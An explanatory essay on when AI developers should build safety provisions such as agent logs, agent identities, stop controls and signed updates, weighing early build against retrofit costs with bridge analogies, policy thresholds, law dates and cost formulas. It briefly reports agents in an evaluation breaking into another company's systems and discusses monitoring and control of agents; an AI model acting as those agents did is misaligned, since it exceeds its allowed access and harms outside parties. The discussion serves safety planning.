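# Building safety provisions into AI systems early, and what it costs to add them later

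## What an early safety provision is, and why timing matters

An architectural provision, or *provision*, is a structural feature of an AI model, software stack, chip or building that a later safety measure, called a *safeguard*, depends on. The provision protects nobody by itself. For example, a record of which AI agent took which action is a provision, and a team that reads the record and shuts down the agent at fault is a safeguard. A company can keep the record for years before it sets up the team. If it sets up the team without having kept the record, the team has nothing to read, and the company needs a *retrofit*, which adds a feature to a system designed, built or sold without it.

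An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training sets the weights. In *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training, the model attempts tasks, a person or a scoring program grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Inference* means running the trained model to answer requests, normally with the weights fixed. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an *agent* as a model combined with an execution loop and tools such as a browser, a telephone line or a place to run code. The loop passes the model's output to the tools and returns the results to the model, so the agent can take many actions without a person stepping in.

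### A bridge with room for a second deck

The George Washington Bridge between New York and New Jersey opened in October 1931 with a single deck, but its design allowed for a second deck underneath when traffic justified it (Gould, 1960, *Design Features Of The George Washington Bridge Lower Deck*). Leon Moisseiff included the future deck's load in his calculations for the towers, according to Structure magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC*. The lower deck opened on 29 August 1962 (New Jersey Monthly, *The George*). In this analogy, the strength built into the towers is the early provision, and the lower deck is a safeguard added later to an AI system.

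For three decades the bridge's owner had paid for strength it was not yet using. A *carrying cost* is the money, speed or simplicity given up for a provision while nobody is using it. *Activation* means turning an unused provision into a working safeguard, and for the bridge this cost a good deal more. Structure magazine puts the lower-deck project at $182 million. The engineers had to shift the tower tops several inches toward the shore, and they added diagonal wind bracing that the 1920s designs for the lower deck had lacked. Gould says the approaches in both states also needed changes.

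The forecast behind the provision was also partly wrong. The original concept put four rapid-transit tracks on the lower deck. The Port of New York Authority instead built six lanes for road vehicles and kept only the possibility of converting the middle two to rail. A provision's *fit* is how well it meets, as built, the need that actually arises. Here the fit was good enough, because the strong towers could support cars as well as trains.

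The owner had bought *option value* in 1931, the worth of being able to act later. De Neufville, Scholtes and Wang (2006), in *Real Options by Spreadsheet*, call such an option a "right, but not an obligation"; their worked case is a car park with columns strong enough for later floors. They say plainly that the right has a price. The Portuguese government spent considerably more at the outset on steel, construction and access to leave room for trains on the bridge over the Tagus, and the railway came many years afterwards. Neither bridge proves that the early spending paid for itself, because nobody had to find out what it would have cost to strengthen a plain bridge under traffic decades later.

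### A log with a field for the agent

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) gives an AI example of an early provision. It proposes a scheme for agents that work across several organisations, which includes an append-only log that a system can add entries to but not remove them from. Each entry records the identity of the agent that made the request, the model that acted, the time, the tool, and a hash of the tool's arguments (a short fingerprint that does not expose the text itself). This part of the scheme flags some requests for later review, such as a single request that reads private data from two or more offices, but it does not block any. The entry format is the provision, and the review is the safeguard it makes possible.

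Developers should settle the format of an agent's log early because a missing field can make it impossible to check later whether the agent followed a rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Suppose the company required a person to approve such emails first, but the log has no field for approvals. Then nobody can determine from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many events the log contains. The paper proves a small proposition that if a rule depends on a field, and none of the relevant entries has that field, compliance is undecidable from the log. Nian, Yuan and colleagues concede that the result is not deep, but it matters because one omission in the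 format can disable a whole class of checks.

What the field contains matters as much as whether it exists. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish one running instance from another, because a log that records only the type of agent cannot separate the actions of identical copies. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) goes further by treating an agent's ID as a container for other information about that instance, such as certifications of how it behaves. This leaves room for needs nobody has specified yet, but makes the format more complicated.

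A field added to a log in March will be missing from January's entries. Nian and colleagues note that investigators cannot recreate evidence that no system captured, though in their experiments they recovered part of the information about responsibility when ordinary logs were missing. The ongoing overhead of capturing evidence seems modest. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

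In 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its evaluation. According to Chocron and colleagues, the two companies learned whose agents they were only when their investigations converged, because the traffic carried no standard marker identifying OpenAI. The same paper proposes a remedy that doesn't require changing the agents. An investigator plants a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, and the company that hosts the model searches its logs for that phrase within a narrow time window. This retrofit depends on an earlier provision, because the host must already keep logs that link each call to a customer's account. It also doesn't work for agents whose operators run the model on their own machines.

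### Build it all, build the provision, or wait

*Real Options* (Sussman, 2010), a teaching note from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, illustrates the choice with another bridge. The builders can put up two decks at once, put up one deck with extra strength so that a second costs less to add, or put up one plain deck and pay the full cost of altering it if they turn out to need more. Two decks cost the most at the start and the plain deck the least. In Sussman's sample figures, the plain deck costs 100 and the strengthened one 105, so the option costs 5, which is wasted if traffic stays low.

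For an AI developer the same choices look like this:

- Build the whole safeguard now: record every agent's actions and staff a team to review them from the first day.
- Build only the provision: record the actions in a format that a later team could use, and leave the reviewing for another time.
- Wait: ship without the record, and retrofit it if the need appears.

Waiting is sensible if a safeguard is unlikely to be needed and would be cheap to add later. Sussman likewise favours the plain deck when low traffic is almost certain. But his example assumes that the second deck is available as soon as the builders decide on it. On the real George Washington Bridge, officials decided to add the deck in 1958 and it opened in 1962, even though the towers were already strong enough to carry it. The time between deciding to have a safeguard and having it work is called the *lead time*. A long lead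 time keeps drivers in queues, but in an AI system it leaves a danger without its safeguard, which matters more. A provision that shortens the lead time can therefore be worth building even if it saves little money.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting lets the developer learn more before spending anything. But David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

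Collingridge's example was the car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, designers in 1908 could have changed the car with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in the petrol. By the time everyone could see these effects, the car was hard to change. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why waiting doesn't help. The effects become evident only as people deploy the technology, scale it up and embed it in economic life, which also entrenches it.

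Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it without much effort or expense. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. An architectural provision directly applies his advice.

Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that early in a technology's life nobody can say how much of it to buy. This objection applies fully to safety provisions. In 1908, for example, no one could have priced the monitoring of air pollution. Mistakes will certainly happen, but if they turn out to be trivial or rare, the money spent on flexibility is wasted. A developer can imagine hundreds of features that might one day help, each with its own carrying cost, and "keep your options open" gives no way to rank them. Croy concludes that some prediction is unavoidable. He thinks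 it is usually possible too, because knowledge comes in degrees. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about the petrol car. When little is known, he would have developers include some easily corrected designs among those they pursue, but not require every design to be easy to correct.

Croy's objection seems right, though a provision often requires a less specific forecast than it suggests. The bridge's designers needed to be right that the crossing would need more capacity, but they didn't need to be right about trains. Genus and Stirling make the related point that knowledge of a class of similar decisions can be enough to avoid the big mistakes, even when people lack knowledge of the particular technology. A developer who can't guess what its agents will do wrong can still be fairly confident that somebody will ask which agent did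 it. When even the kind of need is unclear, Croy's objection holds, and a provision is a guess that takes resources to build.

### Where the choice arises

How quickly a design becomes difficult to change depends largely on its *installed base*, meaning the existing copies, customers, chips or buildings that a change would have to reach. Developers have to choose at each of four layers whether to build in a safety provision early or add it later.

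A trained model is hard to change because developers must train it further and repeat the tests each time they change it, and because they cannot recall weights they have already published.

The software around agents (tools, permissions, message formats, logs) becomes harder to change as other organisations write their own programs to work with it, because those programs must then change at the same time.

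Chips and data centres are physical, so a missing feature usually has to wait for new equipment. This delay is the *turnover time*, or how long new units take to replace the old ones that lack the feature. For example, *attestation*, a device's cryptographic proof of what it is and what software it runs, generally requires a protected key inside the chip. *Security Level 5* (SL5), a level of protection for AI systems meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, involves buildings and networks as well as software. A large data centre also has all the traits that Genus and Stirling list as Collingridge's signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge applied these criteria to nuclear power and the space shuttle, among others.

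The developer's own training environment is made up of the machines, practice tasks and network connections it uses to train and test models. It is hard to change later because current research runs on it, and rebuilding it can mean stopping work, as OpenAI did for a time in 2026.

### What makes a safeguard necessary

A safeguard is early if it is built before it is strictly necessary. It may become necessary because a law requires it, or because the developer's own policy does, such as a published commitment to add certain protections once a model reaches a stated level of ability. It may also be necessary because a danger is already present, whether or not a law or policy requires the safeguard.

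Laws, company policies and dangers differ in how much warning they give. A law often sets a date, so a developer can subtract the lead time to find the latest day to start. A policy tied to a test of ability sets no date, and the need arises when the test result comes in. If the lead time is a year and the result comes in three months, the developer must hold the model back, run it unprotected or rewrite the policy. A danger may come without warning and, unlike a policy, can't be rewritten. On the day Hugging Face found agents in its systems, it needed to know whose they were, whether or not any law or company policy required an answer.

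The latest date to start work on a safeguard is therefore the earliest of these dates minus the lead time. A developer that plans only around legal deadlines may think it is starting early when it is already late.

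## Listing the future needs worth preparing for

A developer can work out the latest date to start on a safeguard only after identifying the need for it. It can look for future needs in AI developers' safety policies, laws with fixed dates, incidents at other companies, and trends in what models can do.

### Thresholds in safety policies

Large AI developers publish policies that describe which model abilities they would consider dangerous and what protections they plan to have by the time models reach them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for AI that can automate research. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a likely reason. For example, if the effective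 scale of models, counting both more computing and better methods, normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would fit two years of growth into one and make it 81-fold.

For this threshold, Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state. The company would keep central logs of all critical AI-development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI. Such logs should be listed as a need early because nobody can fill them in afterwards.

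Anthropic is less exact about the protections than about the threshold. It says it can't yet give highly specific detail on what safety will require, and it describes its roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level, while the current version makes the commitment to delay depend on what competitors do. A developer that copies a need from a policy should therefore also record the danger behind it, because the danger remains even if the policy is weakened.

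OpenAI's policy shows how little warning a developer can get before a threshold applies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company had concluded "last night", after evaluations over the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the level on 1 September. Any safeguard that takes months to build had to be started before those evaluations. By 18 August OpenAI was also rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

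In an April 2026 addition to an older post, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced an earlier warning, the Tracked Capability Level. According to a Substack summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this level triggers an assessment and proportionate protections once a risk is significant but before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. A developer could start building the safeguard for the critical level when a model reaches the tracked level. This works only if the safeguard can be finished before models reach the critical level.

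METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight developers, including Microsoft and NVIDIA, whose policies also set conditions for halting development. A company that makes this promise should add the ability to stop a training run on short notice to its list of future needs.

### Laws, and the systems they exempt

Company policies sometimes turn into law. GovAI says they served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Before planning around a law's date, a developer has to find out whether the law covers systems already in use. The EU AI Act treats existing systems in several ways, mostly under Article 111:

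- Its bans on certain practices apply to old and new systems alike.
- Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.
- High-risk systems already on the market at a cut-off date, such as software that screens job applicants, stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

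The original cut-off for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus moved the cut-off for existing systems to the same dates. Under that rule, a hiring tool launched in November 2027 would be exempt from duties that apply to the same tool launched in January 2028.

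Article 50 of the Act separately requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, starting on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until 2 February 2027, but the political agreement of May 2026 shortened this to 2 December 2026. Since these dates have moved, a developer should note which version of the text each date came from and recheck it before relying on it.

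An exemption lowers the cost of waiting, because the law may never require a retrofit for a product that ships before the cut-off. It may also reward a company for rushing a product out. And it gives the owner a reason to avoid large safety retrofits later, because a retrofit that counts as a significant change in design brings the product under the full rules.

Owners of existing systems also ask for more time to comply. *We have already failed to secure AI*, a 2023 post by Venture in Security, notes that California hospitals were still asking for extensions about 30 years after the state set its seismic standards. An extension doesn't make an old hospital safer in an earthquake, and a developer whose product is exempt should likewise keep the underlying danger on its list.

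### Incidents and trends

A developer can learn from another company's incident by asking which safety provisions would have been needed. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a "Control Room" that stops further model output from research work within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The control sits in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research project has no off switch of its own. Other developers can plan for the same need and put their control in the same place, but they should choose their own time limit, since an agent can send a lot of data in 35 seconds.

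Trends in test results can suggest when a safeguard will be needed. Suppose a developer's last three models, released three months apart, passed 20%, 35% and 50% of a test of some dangerous ability, and its policy requires a safeguard at 80%. If scores keep rising at the same rate, they will reach 80% in six months. If the safeguard takes nine months to build, the developer should have started three months ago. Abilities can jump between models, though, so trends are more useful for choosing which needs to examine first than for predicting dates.

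Proposals are also worth checking. Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI called on developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of ability. Developers would first have to show that they can monitor their models' behaviour, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report. The proposal isn't binding, but it gives developers a reason to check whether they could meet it.

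### Writing a need that somebody can test

"We need good oversight of our agents" is too vague to build or test. It is more useful to write each need in the form *if X happens, we must be able to do Y within time T*. X should be an event that somebody would notice, and Y should be something staff can attempt in a drill. T starts when X happens.

For example, if an outside company reports that one of our agents broke into its systems, we must be able to find the account and the running copy responsible within four hours, for any action in the past six months. To test this, a colleague picks an old action at random, tells the team only what an outsider would know, and times the search. Without the six-month requirement, a team that switched on its log only after the report would appear to meet the need.

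The developer can remove many entries from the list by comparing T with the lead time. If it could build Y from nothing within T, it can wait until X happens. For example, a law might give developers a year's notice to publish a summary of their safety tests, which takes two weeks to write. But if tracing an agent within four hours of a complaint requires a log that takes three months to build and another six months to fill, the developer must do some of the work before X or accept that it will fail.

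Published policies often leave out the time limit, T. In Anthropic's table, for instance, the entry for central logs doesn't limit how long a search may take. The developer has to choose a figure, and a rough one is enough to start with because the first drill will show whether it is realistic.

### The programmers' case against building early

Programmers have a long-running argument about whether to build for needs they expect but don't yet have. Fowler (2015), in *Yagni*, makes the case against. The name stands for "you aren't gonna need it". He imagines a company that insures ships and is writing software to price the risk of storms. In six months it will also have to price the risk of piracy, which would take two months to program, so the team considers doing that work now. Fowler would have it wait, because building early can cost the company in four ways:

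- *Build*: the work is wasted if the pirates disappear.
- *Delay*: storm insurance goes on sale two months late, and the company loses that revenue.
- *Carry*: the extra code makes every other change slower until someone uses it.
- *Repair*: the team learns things in the meantime and finds that it built the right feature in the wrong way.

Fowler estimates that a feature has at least a two-in-three chance of being unnecessary. He bases this on a Microsoft study in which only a third of features improved the metrics they were meant to improve.

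Kent Beck, who named the advice, thinks building early is a bad choice even when the team has correctly guessed what it will need. In *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, he argues that building early gives up the option to wait and build the right thing once the team knows more. He answers the objection that a retrofit will be expensive by saying that this "is itself a prediction".

Other programmers accept the rule but list exceptions. Willison (2021), in *PAGNIs* ("probably are gonna need its"), makes an exception when adding a feature later would take far more work, or when experience shows that the benefit will be many times the early effort. One of his examples is a switch that makes old copies of a mobile app display an upgrade notice. A company can't add the switch to copies already installed.

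Plant's *YAGNI exceptions* recommends including version numbers in message formats, especially when the developer doesn't control both ends of the connection. It also recommends collecting a bit more data than the developer needs now, unless the data is sensitive, because the developer can always delete it later. Kaplan-Moss's *Probably Are Gonna Need It* adds security features to the list, including records of who did what. It warns about tools that let support staff log in as a customer, because if the two logins look identical, nobody can tell afterwards whether the staff member or the customer acted.

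An AI agent that uses a person's login creates the same problem. Giving the agent its own identity is fairly easy before customers depend on it, and doing so later won't separate the agent's old entries from the person's. This looks like a good exception to Yagni.

Fowler's yagni rule is a stronger argument against adding full monitoring early. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. For a small developer still years away from having a dangerous model, that would be a large carrying cost with very little benefit. It could keep the records and leave the monitoring for later. The rule also applies to writing software now to export the log in every format a regulator might choose. Most of that work would be wasted, and the developer can write the right exporter once it knows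 the format.

Beck's argument depends on the option staying open while the developer waits. It usually does when the developer owns the code and can change it at any time. But a developer who waits until Tuesday can't record Monday's actions, or add an upgrade switch to copies of an app that customers have already installed. In these cases, waiting gives up the option Beck wants to protect. A reader made a related objection under the essay, that keeping options open is best only when changing the code later takes no effort. Beck replied that he had seen that failure, and had also seen people wrongly insist that they would need something.

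The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Fowler doesn't apply his rule to features that add no complexity, or to work that makes software easier to change. He recommends keeping error messages in a table early on so that someone can translate them later. The evidence on both sides is thin. The Microsoft figure is about product features and applies poorly to safety, because a safety provision may be worth building even if nobody ever uses it, as with a fire door. The exceptions to Fowler's rule are based on programmers' experience, and Willison admits that one item on his own list wouldn't be particularly hard to add later. Fowler also warns that people remember the difficult retrofits better than the work they saved by waiting. I'd expect an AI developer to justify a provision before building it early, unless the chance to build it is about to run out.

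### Needs that nobody can name yet

Any list of future needs will miss some. Grossman (2026), in *AI Security will be Bolted On*, points out that attackers discovered many of the standard ways to break into software only after the technology was widely used. The designers weren't careless, since the research didn't exist yet. He expects the same with AI, and adds that money spent on theoretical risks can't be spent on whatever is causing real losses.

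He is probably right that developers can't predict the attacks. But he also tells them to monitor and restrict the places where AI can take actions, reach sensitive data or set off other systems, which they can do without knowing what the attack will be. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend a similar design in which the model proposes an action, a separate system decides whether to allow it, and a record shows the evidence used and the rule that permitted it. Theirs is a perspective paper with no new measurements, so they argue for the design but don't test it.

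A few provisions are useful across many such surprises:

- Logs help investigators reconstruct an event, whether the cause was an attacker, a faulty model or a careless employee.
- Separate identities for agents let a developer block one agent without blocking the rest.
- Isolation limits what a model can reach, whatever it tries to do there.
- Signed updates let a developer repair flaws that it discovers later. The software accepts a new version only if it carries the developer's cryptographic signature, so an attacker can't easily use the same route.

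These provisions also bring risks. Logs can hold personal data, and a thief who gets the signing key could alter every copy of the software. A general provision can also fail to meet a specific need, as when a log lacks a field an investigator needs. Developers should therefore check each general provision against several specific needs on their list.

### Screening the list

A hypothetical developer hosts a large model, sells an office agent that customers install on their computers, and plans to publish the weights of a smaller model next year. It considers four futures: a law or contract requires new evidence or features (*law*), an agent harms an outsider (*harm*), a test reveals a dangerous ability (*test*), and someone tries to steal or tamper with its systems (*theft*).

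For each need, the developer estimates the lead time, counts the futures in which meeting the need would help, and asks whether a decision to leave the feature out could be reversed. The developer shouldn't combine these into one score. For example, proof of which chip ran the model helps in only two futures, but it stays on the list because new chips take years to arrive. The developer estimates cost later, because careful estimates are worth making only for the needs that remain.

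The lead times in the table are illustrative. Unusually, withdrawing published weights fails the screen because no provision can reliably do it, since anyone with a copy can keep it offline. The developer has to address that need when deciding whether to publish.

| Need | Lead time | Futures served | Reversibility if left out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If an outsider reports harm, trace the agent within 4 hours, for any action in the past 6 months | 9 months, including 6 to fill the log | 3: law, harm, theft | None for missing records | Keep |
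| If an agent misbehaves, stop all its hosted copies within 1 minute | 3 months | 3: harm, test, theft | Good, but agents run without a stop control meanwhile | Keep |
| If a test finds a dangerous ability, move training off the internet within 1 day | 6 months | 3: harm, test, theft | Partial: training stops during the rebuild | Keep |
| If someone finds a flaw in the installed agent, send every copy a signed update within 7 days | 2 months | 3: law, harm, theft | Poor: old copies have no updater | Keep |
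| If a customer or law requires it, prove within 1 week which chip and software ran the model | 2 years or more | 2: law, theft | Poor until new chips arrive | Keep |
| If a law requires marks on AI-generated content, mark all new output by the legal date | 3 months | 1: law | Good for new output | Schedule from the legal date |
| If a regulator chooses a log format, export the log in it within 3 months | 1 month | 1: law | Good | Drop until the regulator chooses |
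| If published weights prove dangerous, withdraw every copy within 1 day | No reliable method | 1: test | None after publication | Settle before publishing |

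## Estimating what it will cost to add the feature later

Five needs survived the hypothetical developer's screening, and it now has to estimate what each would cost to meet by retrofit. One formula covers most cases:

*L = F + N·u + D·w*

*L* is the cost of adding the feature late. *F* is the cost of redesign, which includes settling how the feature should work, changing the central software and testing the result. The developer pays *F* once, however many customers it has. *N* is the number of units in use when the retrofit starts, and *u* is the cost of changing one unit, such as one customer's program or one chip. *D* is the number of days the work interrupts normal business, and *w* is the cost of each day. When a retrofit forces a developer to halt training, as OpenAI did for a time in 2026, *D·w* may be the largest part of *L*.

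### An identity field for an agent platform

A hypothetical company sells access to AI agents. Its customers write their own programs, called integrations, to send the agents work and collect the results. The messages have no field that identifies an individual agent. The company wants to add one so that it can revoke an agent's identity and have every integration refuse that agent from then on.

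The company puts the redesign at $2 million. Helping a customer update an integration, and checking that it works, costs $50. The company also expects to suspend part of its service for six days at $500,000 a day, or $3 million in all. With 10,000 integrations, the retrofit costs:

*L* = $2M + (10,000 × $50) + $3M = $5.5M

With 100,000 integrations, adding the feature costs $10 million. The number of integrations has grown tenfold, but the cost has less than doubled because $5 million of it is fixed.

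The next tenfold increase is much more expensive. A million integrations would bring the cost to $55 million, nearly all of it for updating them one by one. These updates cost as much as the fixed costs when the number of integrations equals the fixed costs divided by *u*, which here is $5 million divided by $50, or 100,000. Well below that number, growth adds little to the total cost, while well above it the total rises almost in proportion to the number of integrations.

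The company can estimate the cost of a delay in the same way. If it gains 2,000 integrations a month, each month of waiting adds $100,000 to the cost of the eventual retrofit. That might be a reasonable price for learning more about what the field should contain.

### When the cost grows faster

The example assumes that every integration costs the same $50 to change, which is optimistic.

The customers own the integrations, so they have to do some of the work. Suppose each integration takes half a day of an engineer's time, which costs the customer $400. Across 100,000 integrations that comes to $40 million, four times the company's own cost, and *L* includes none of it. The company should estimate this cost anyway, because customers who get little from the change will put it off, ask for money or leave.

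Some customers will also be much harder to help. The engineer who wrote the integration may have left, or the customer may have forgotten that it exists. If 5% of the 100,000 integrations cost $2,000 each to change, those 5,000 cost $10 million, while the other 95,000, at $50 each, cost $4.75 million. A trial with volunteers would underestimate the total, since volunteers are likely to be easy cases.

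Compatibility adds to the cost because, until the last customer has moved, the company must support both the old and new formats and test each change against both. Five engineers doing this for two years at $200,000 a year each would cost $2 million, as much as the original redesign. The problem is worse if customers' programs also exchange messages with each other, because any pair that does could fail. There are about 50 million possible pairs among 10,000 integrations and about 5 billion, a hundred times as many, among 100,000, though most pairs will never exchange a message.

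Some units cannot be updated remotely. In the comments on The Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021), the blogger notes that updates become extremely expensive when a device has no suitable external connection, because customers must ship it back or somebody must visit. A connection solves most of that problem, but it also tempts the maker to ship before testing fully, and a reader adds that delivering updates securely costs money. For a chip that lacks the necessary circuit, *u* is the price of a new chip, and the owner must also wait out the turnover time.

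The cost of interruption can also grow with the business. If a company with ten times the customers loses ten times as much on each day of suspended service, *D·w* rises from $3 million to $30 million. The table compares these cases, in millions of dollars.

| Case | Redesign (*F*) | Changing units (*N·u*) | Interruption (*D·w*) | Total (*L*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 integrations | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
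| 100,000 integrations | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 100,000, of which 5% cost $2,000 each | 2 | 14.75 | 3 | 19.75 |
| 100,000, with each day of interruption ten times as costly | 2 | 5 | 30 | 37 |
| 1,000,000 integrations | 2 | 50 | 3 | 55 |

### The harm while the safeguard is missing

The formula leaves out *H*, the expected harm while the safeguard is missing. Suppose with 10,000 integrations there is a 1% chance each month that an agent does $20 million of damage that a revocable identity would have prevented. *H* is then $200,000 a month, or $1.8 million over a nine-month lead time.

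Keeping this figure separate from *L* lets a developer see when a cheap retrofit is urgent or an expensive one can wait. *L* consists mostly of engineering time, which a developer can estimate from past projects, while the 1% is a guess. The developer and its customers also pay for the retrofit, whereas much of the harm falls on outsiders who never chose the product.

*H* can also grow faster than *L*. If ten times as many integrations make such an incident ten times as likely, the expected harm over nine months rises from $1.8 million to $18 million. The same growth raises the cost of the retrofit from $5.5 million to $10 million. In this example, the increase in expected harm is a much better reason to build early than the increase in retrofit cost.

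### The claim that late changes cost a hundred times more

So far *F* has stayed at $2 million however long the company waits. Many engineers would object that redesign itself gets far more expensive with time. Much of the support for this belief comes from Barry Boehm, who studied software costs at the American defence contractor TRW.

*Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (Boehm, 1983) plots the cost of fixing an error against the stage when it was found. The stages run from requirements, when the team describes what the software must do, to operation, when customers are using it. The data came from TRW, IBM, GTE and Bell Labs. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) interprets Boehm's curve as showing a hundredfold rise for large projects, all of it before delivery. Boehm attributed the rise to the need to rework and retest everything built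 on the mistake, including designs, code, documents and training material. He drew a separate, flatter line for smaller projects.

Boehm later qualified the claim. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design, but that the ratio is nearer 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, wrote that the largest ratio he had seen was 50 to 200 times, for mistakes in requirements that reached customers. That figure came from a 1988 paper by Boehm and Philip Papaccio.

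Boehm and Basili also noted that good architecture can greatly reduce the ratio, even in large critical systems, because it confines most fixes to small, separate modules. Their example is a system of a million lines of code, which Menzies and colleagues identify as missile-defence software in which design changes took only about twice the effort of changes to code and tests. An AI developer can apply the same method by passing all identity checks through one module. A later change to those checks will then probably take less work, even if nobody can yet predict what it will be.

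Laurent Bossavit, a programmer who traced such figures back to their sources, found that people had often passed them on without reading the originals. His main case in *Diseased disciplines* is a 1999 chart by Robert Grady, which covered only errors found after release and showed that those made earliest cost the most to fix. Authors nevertheless kept citing it as proof that an error in the requirements costs more to fix the later it is found. Ten years before the chart, writing about what seems to be the same study, Grady had admitted that it "didn't accurately record the engineering times to fix the defects". He had filled in averages from other people's studies.

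Bossavit's notes in *Rubric* cover a second set of figures for the average cost of fixing a defect: $139 in requirements, $455 in design, $977 in coding, $7,136 in testing and $14,102 in maintenance. Later publications, including a leading textbook, credited the figures to Boehm and Basili's paper, which doesn't contain them. Bossavit traced them to the software for Safeguard, an American anti-missile programme, and the costs date from about 1975. A manager who uses the ratio between these costs today is probably relying on one military project from half a century ago.

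Bossavit thinks the evidence behind Boehm's own curve is poor too. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect* (2013) reports his finding that one of the studies Boehm relied on showed the opposite of the curve, by 2 to 1.

Morgan (2018) pointed out in *Bossavit's Leprechauns book*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that bad evidence doesn't make a claim false. The claim remains unproven, and proper controlled trials would be difficult and expensive. A reader of Bossavit's post defended the basic reasoning without statistics. If a programmer divides up a program badly, all later code built on those parts inherits the problem, so correcting it means changing more and more code. But the same reader also explained why defect data could exaggerate the effect. Errors that stay hidden for a long time tend to be in complicated code, where any fix is expensive. A late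 fix may therefore cost more because the error was difficult, and finding it sooner might have saved little.

### The study of 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues ran what they believe is the largest test of the claim. They used records from 171 software projects between 2006 and 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. The developers had logged their working time in minutes and noted the stages at which each defect was introduced and removed.

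The researchers divided the total time spent on each checking task by the number of defects the task removed. They concede that this can overstate the time a fix takes when a slow set of tests finds only a few defects. Because testing comes late, the method probably favored finding that late fixes take longer. They then grouped the defects by the stage that introduced them and checked whether removing them late took longer than removing them early. They counted a difference only if it was statistically significant at 99% confidence and more than trivially large.

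Almost no type of defect took much longer to remove when it was found later. Coding defects took a median of 10 minutes to remove in code review and 13 minutes in system testing, when the team tests the whole product. The one exception was planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes to remove in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing, a threefold increase that is still far below a hundredfold one.

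The results don't rule out a smaller effect. Mistakes in requirements took a median of 13 minutes to fix at the first review and 33 minutes in integration testing, when the team first runs the separate parts together. In all four groups with figures for integration testing, fixes at that stage took between 1.4 and 2.5 times as long as fixes at the first check. But individual fix times varied so widely that the researchers couldn't distinguish these increases from chance. The Shape of Code found a clearer trend in about 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project, where the time to fix a defect grew roughly with the square root of the number of stages it had survived. If that pattern holds, a defect that survives four stages takes twice as long to fix as one that survives one.

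The 171 projects were also much smaller than a project to build a large AI system, with a median team of six people and a median length of about two months. All the teams had adopted the Team Software Process, a method that emphasises planning and frequent review, so they may have been unusually good at keeping mistakes easy to fix. Menzies and colleagues don't claim that their result holds for other teams. They allow that late changes may still be very expensive in very large systems, or in a basic architecture such as the design of an aircraft carrier.

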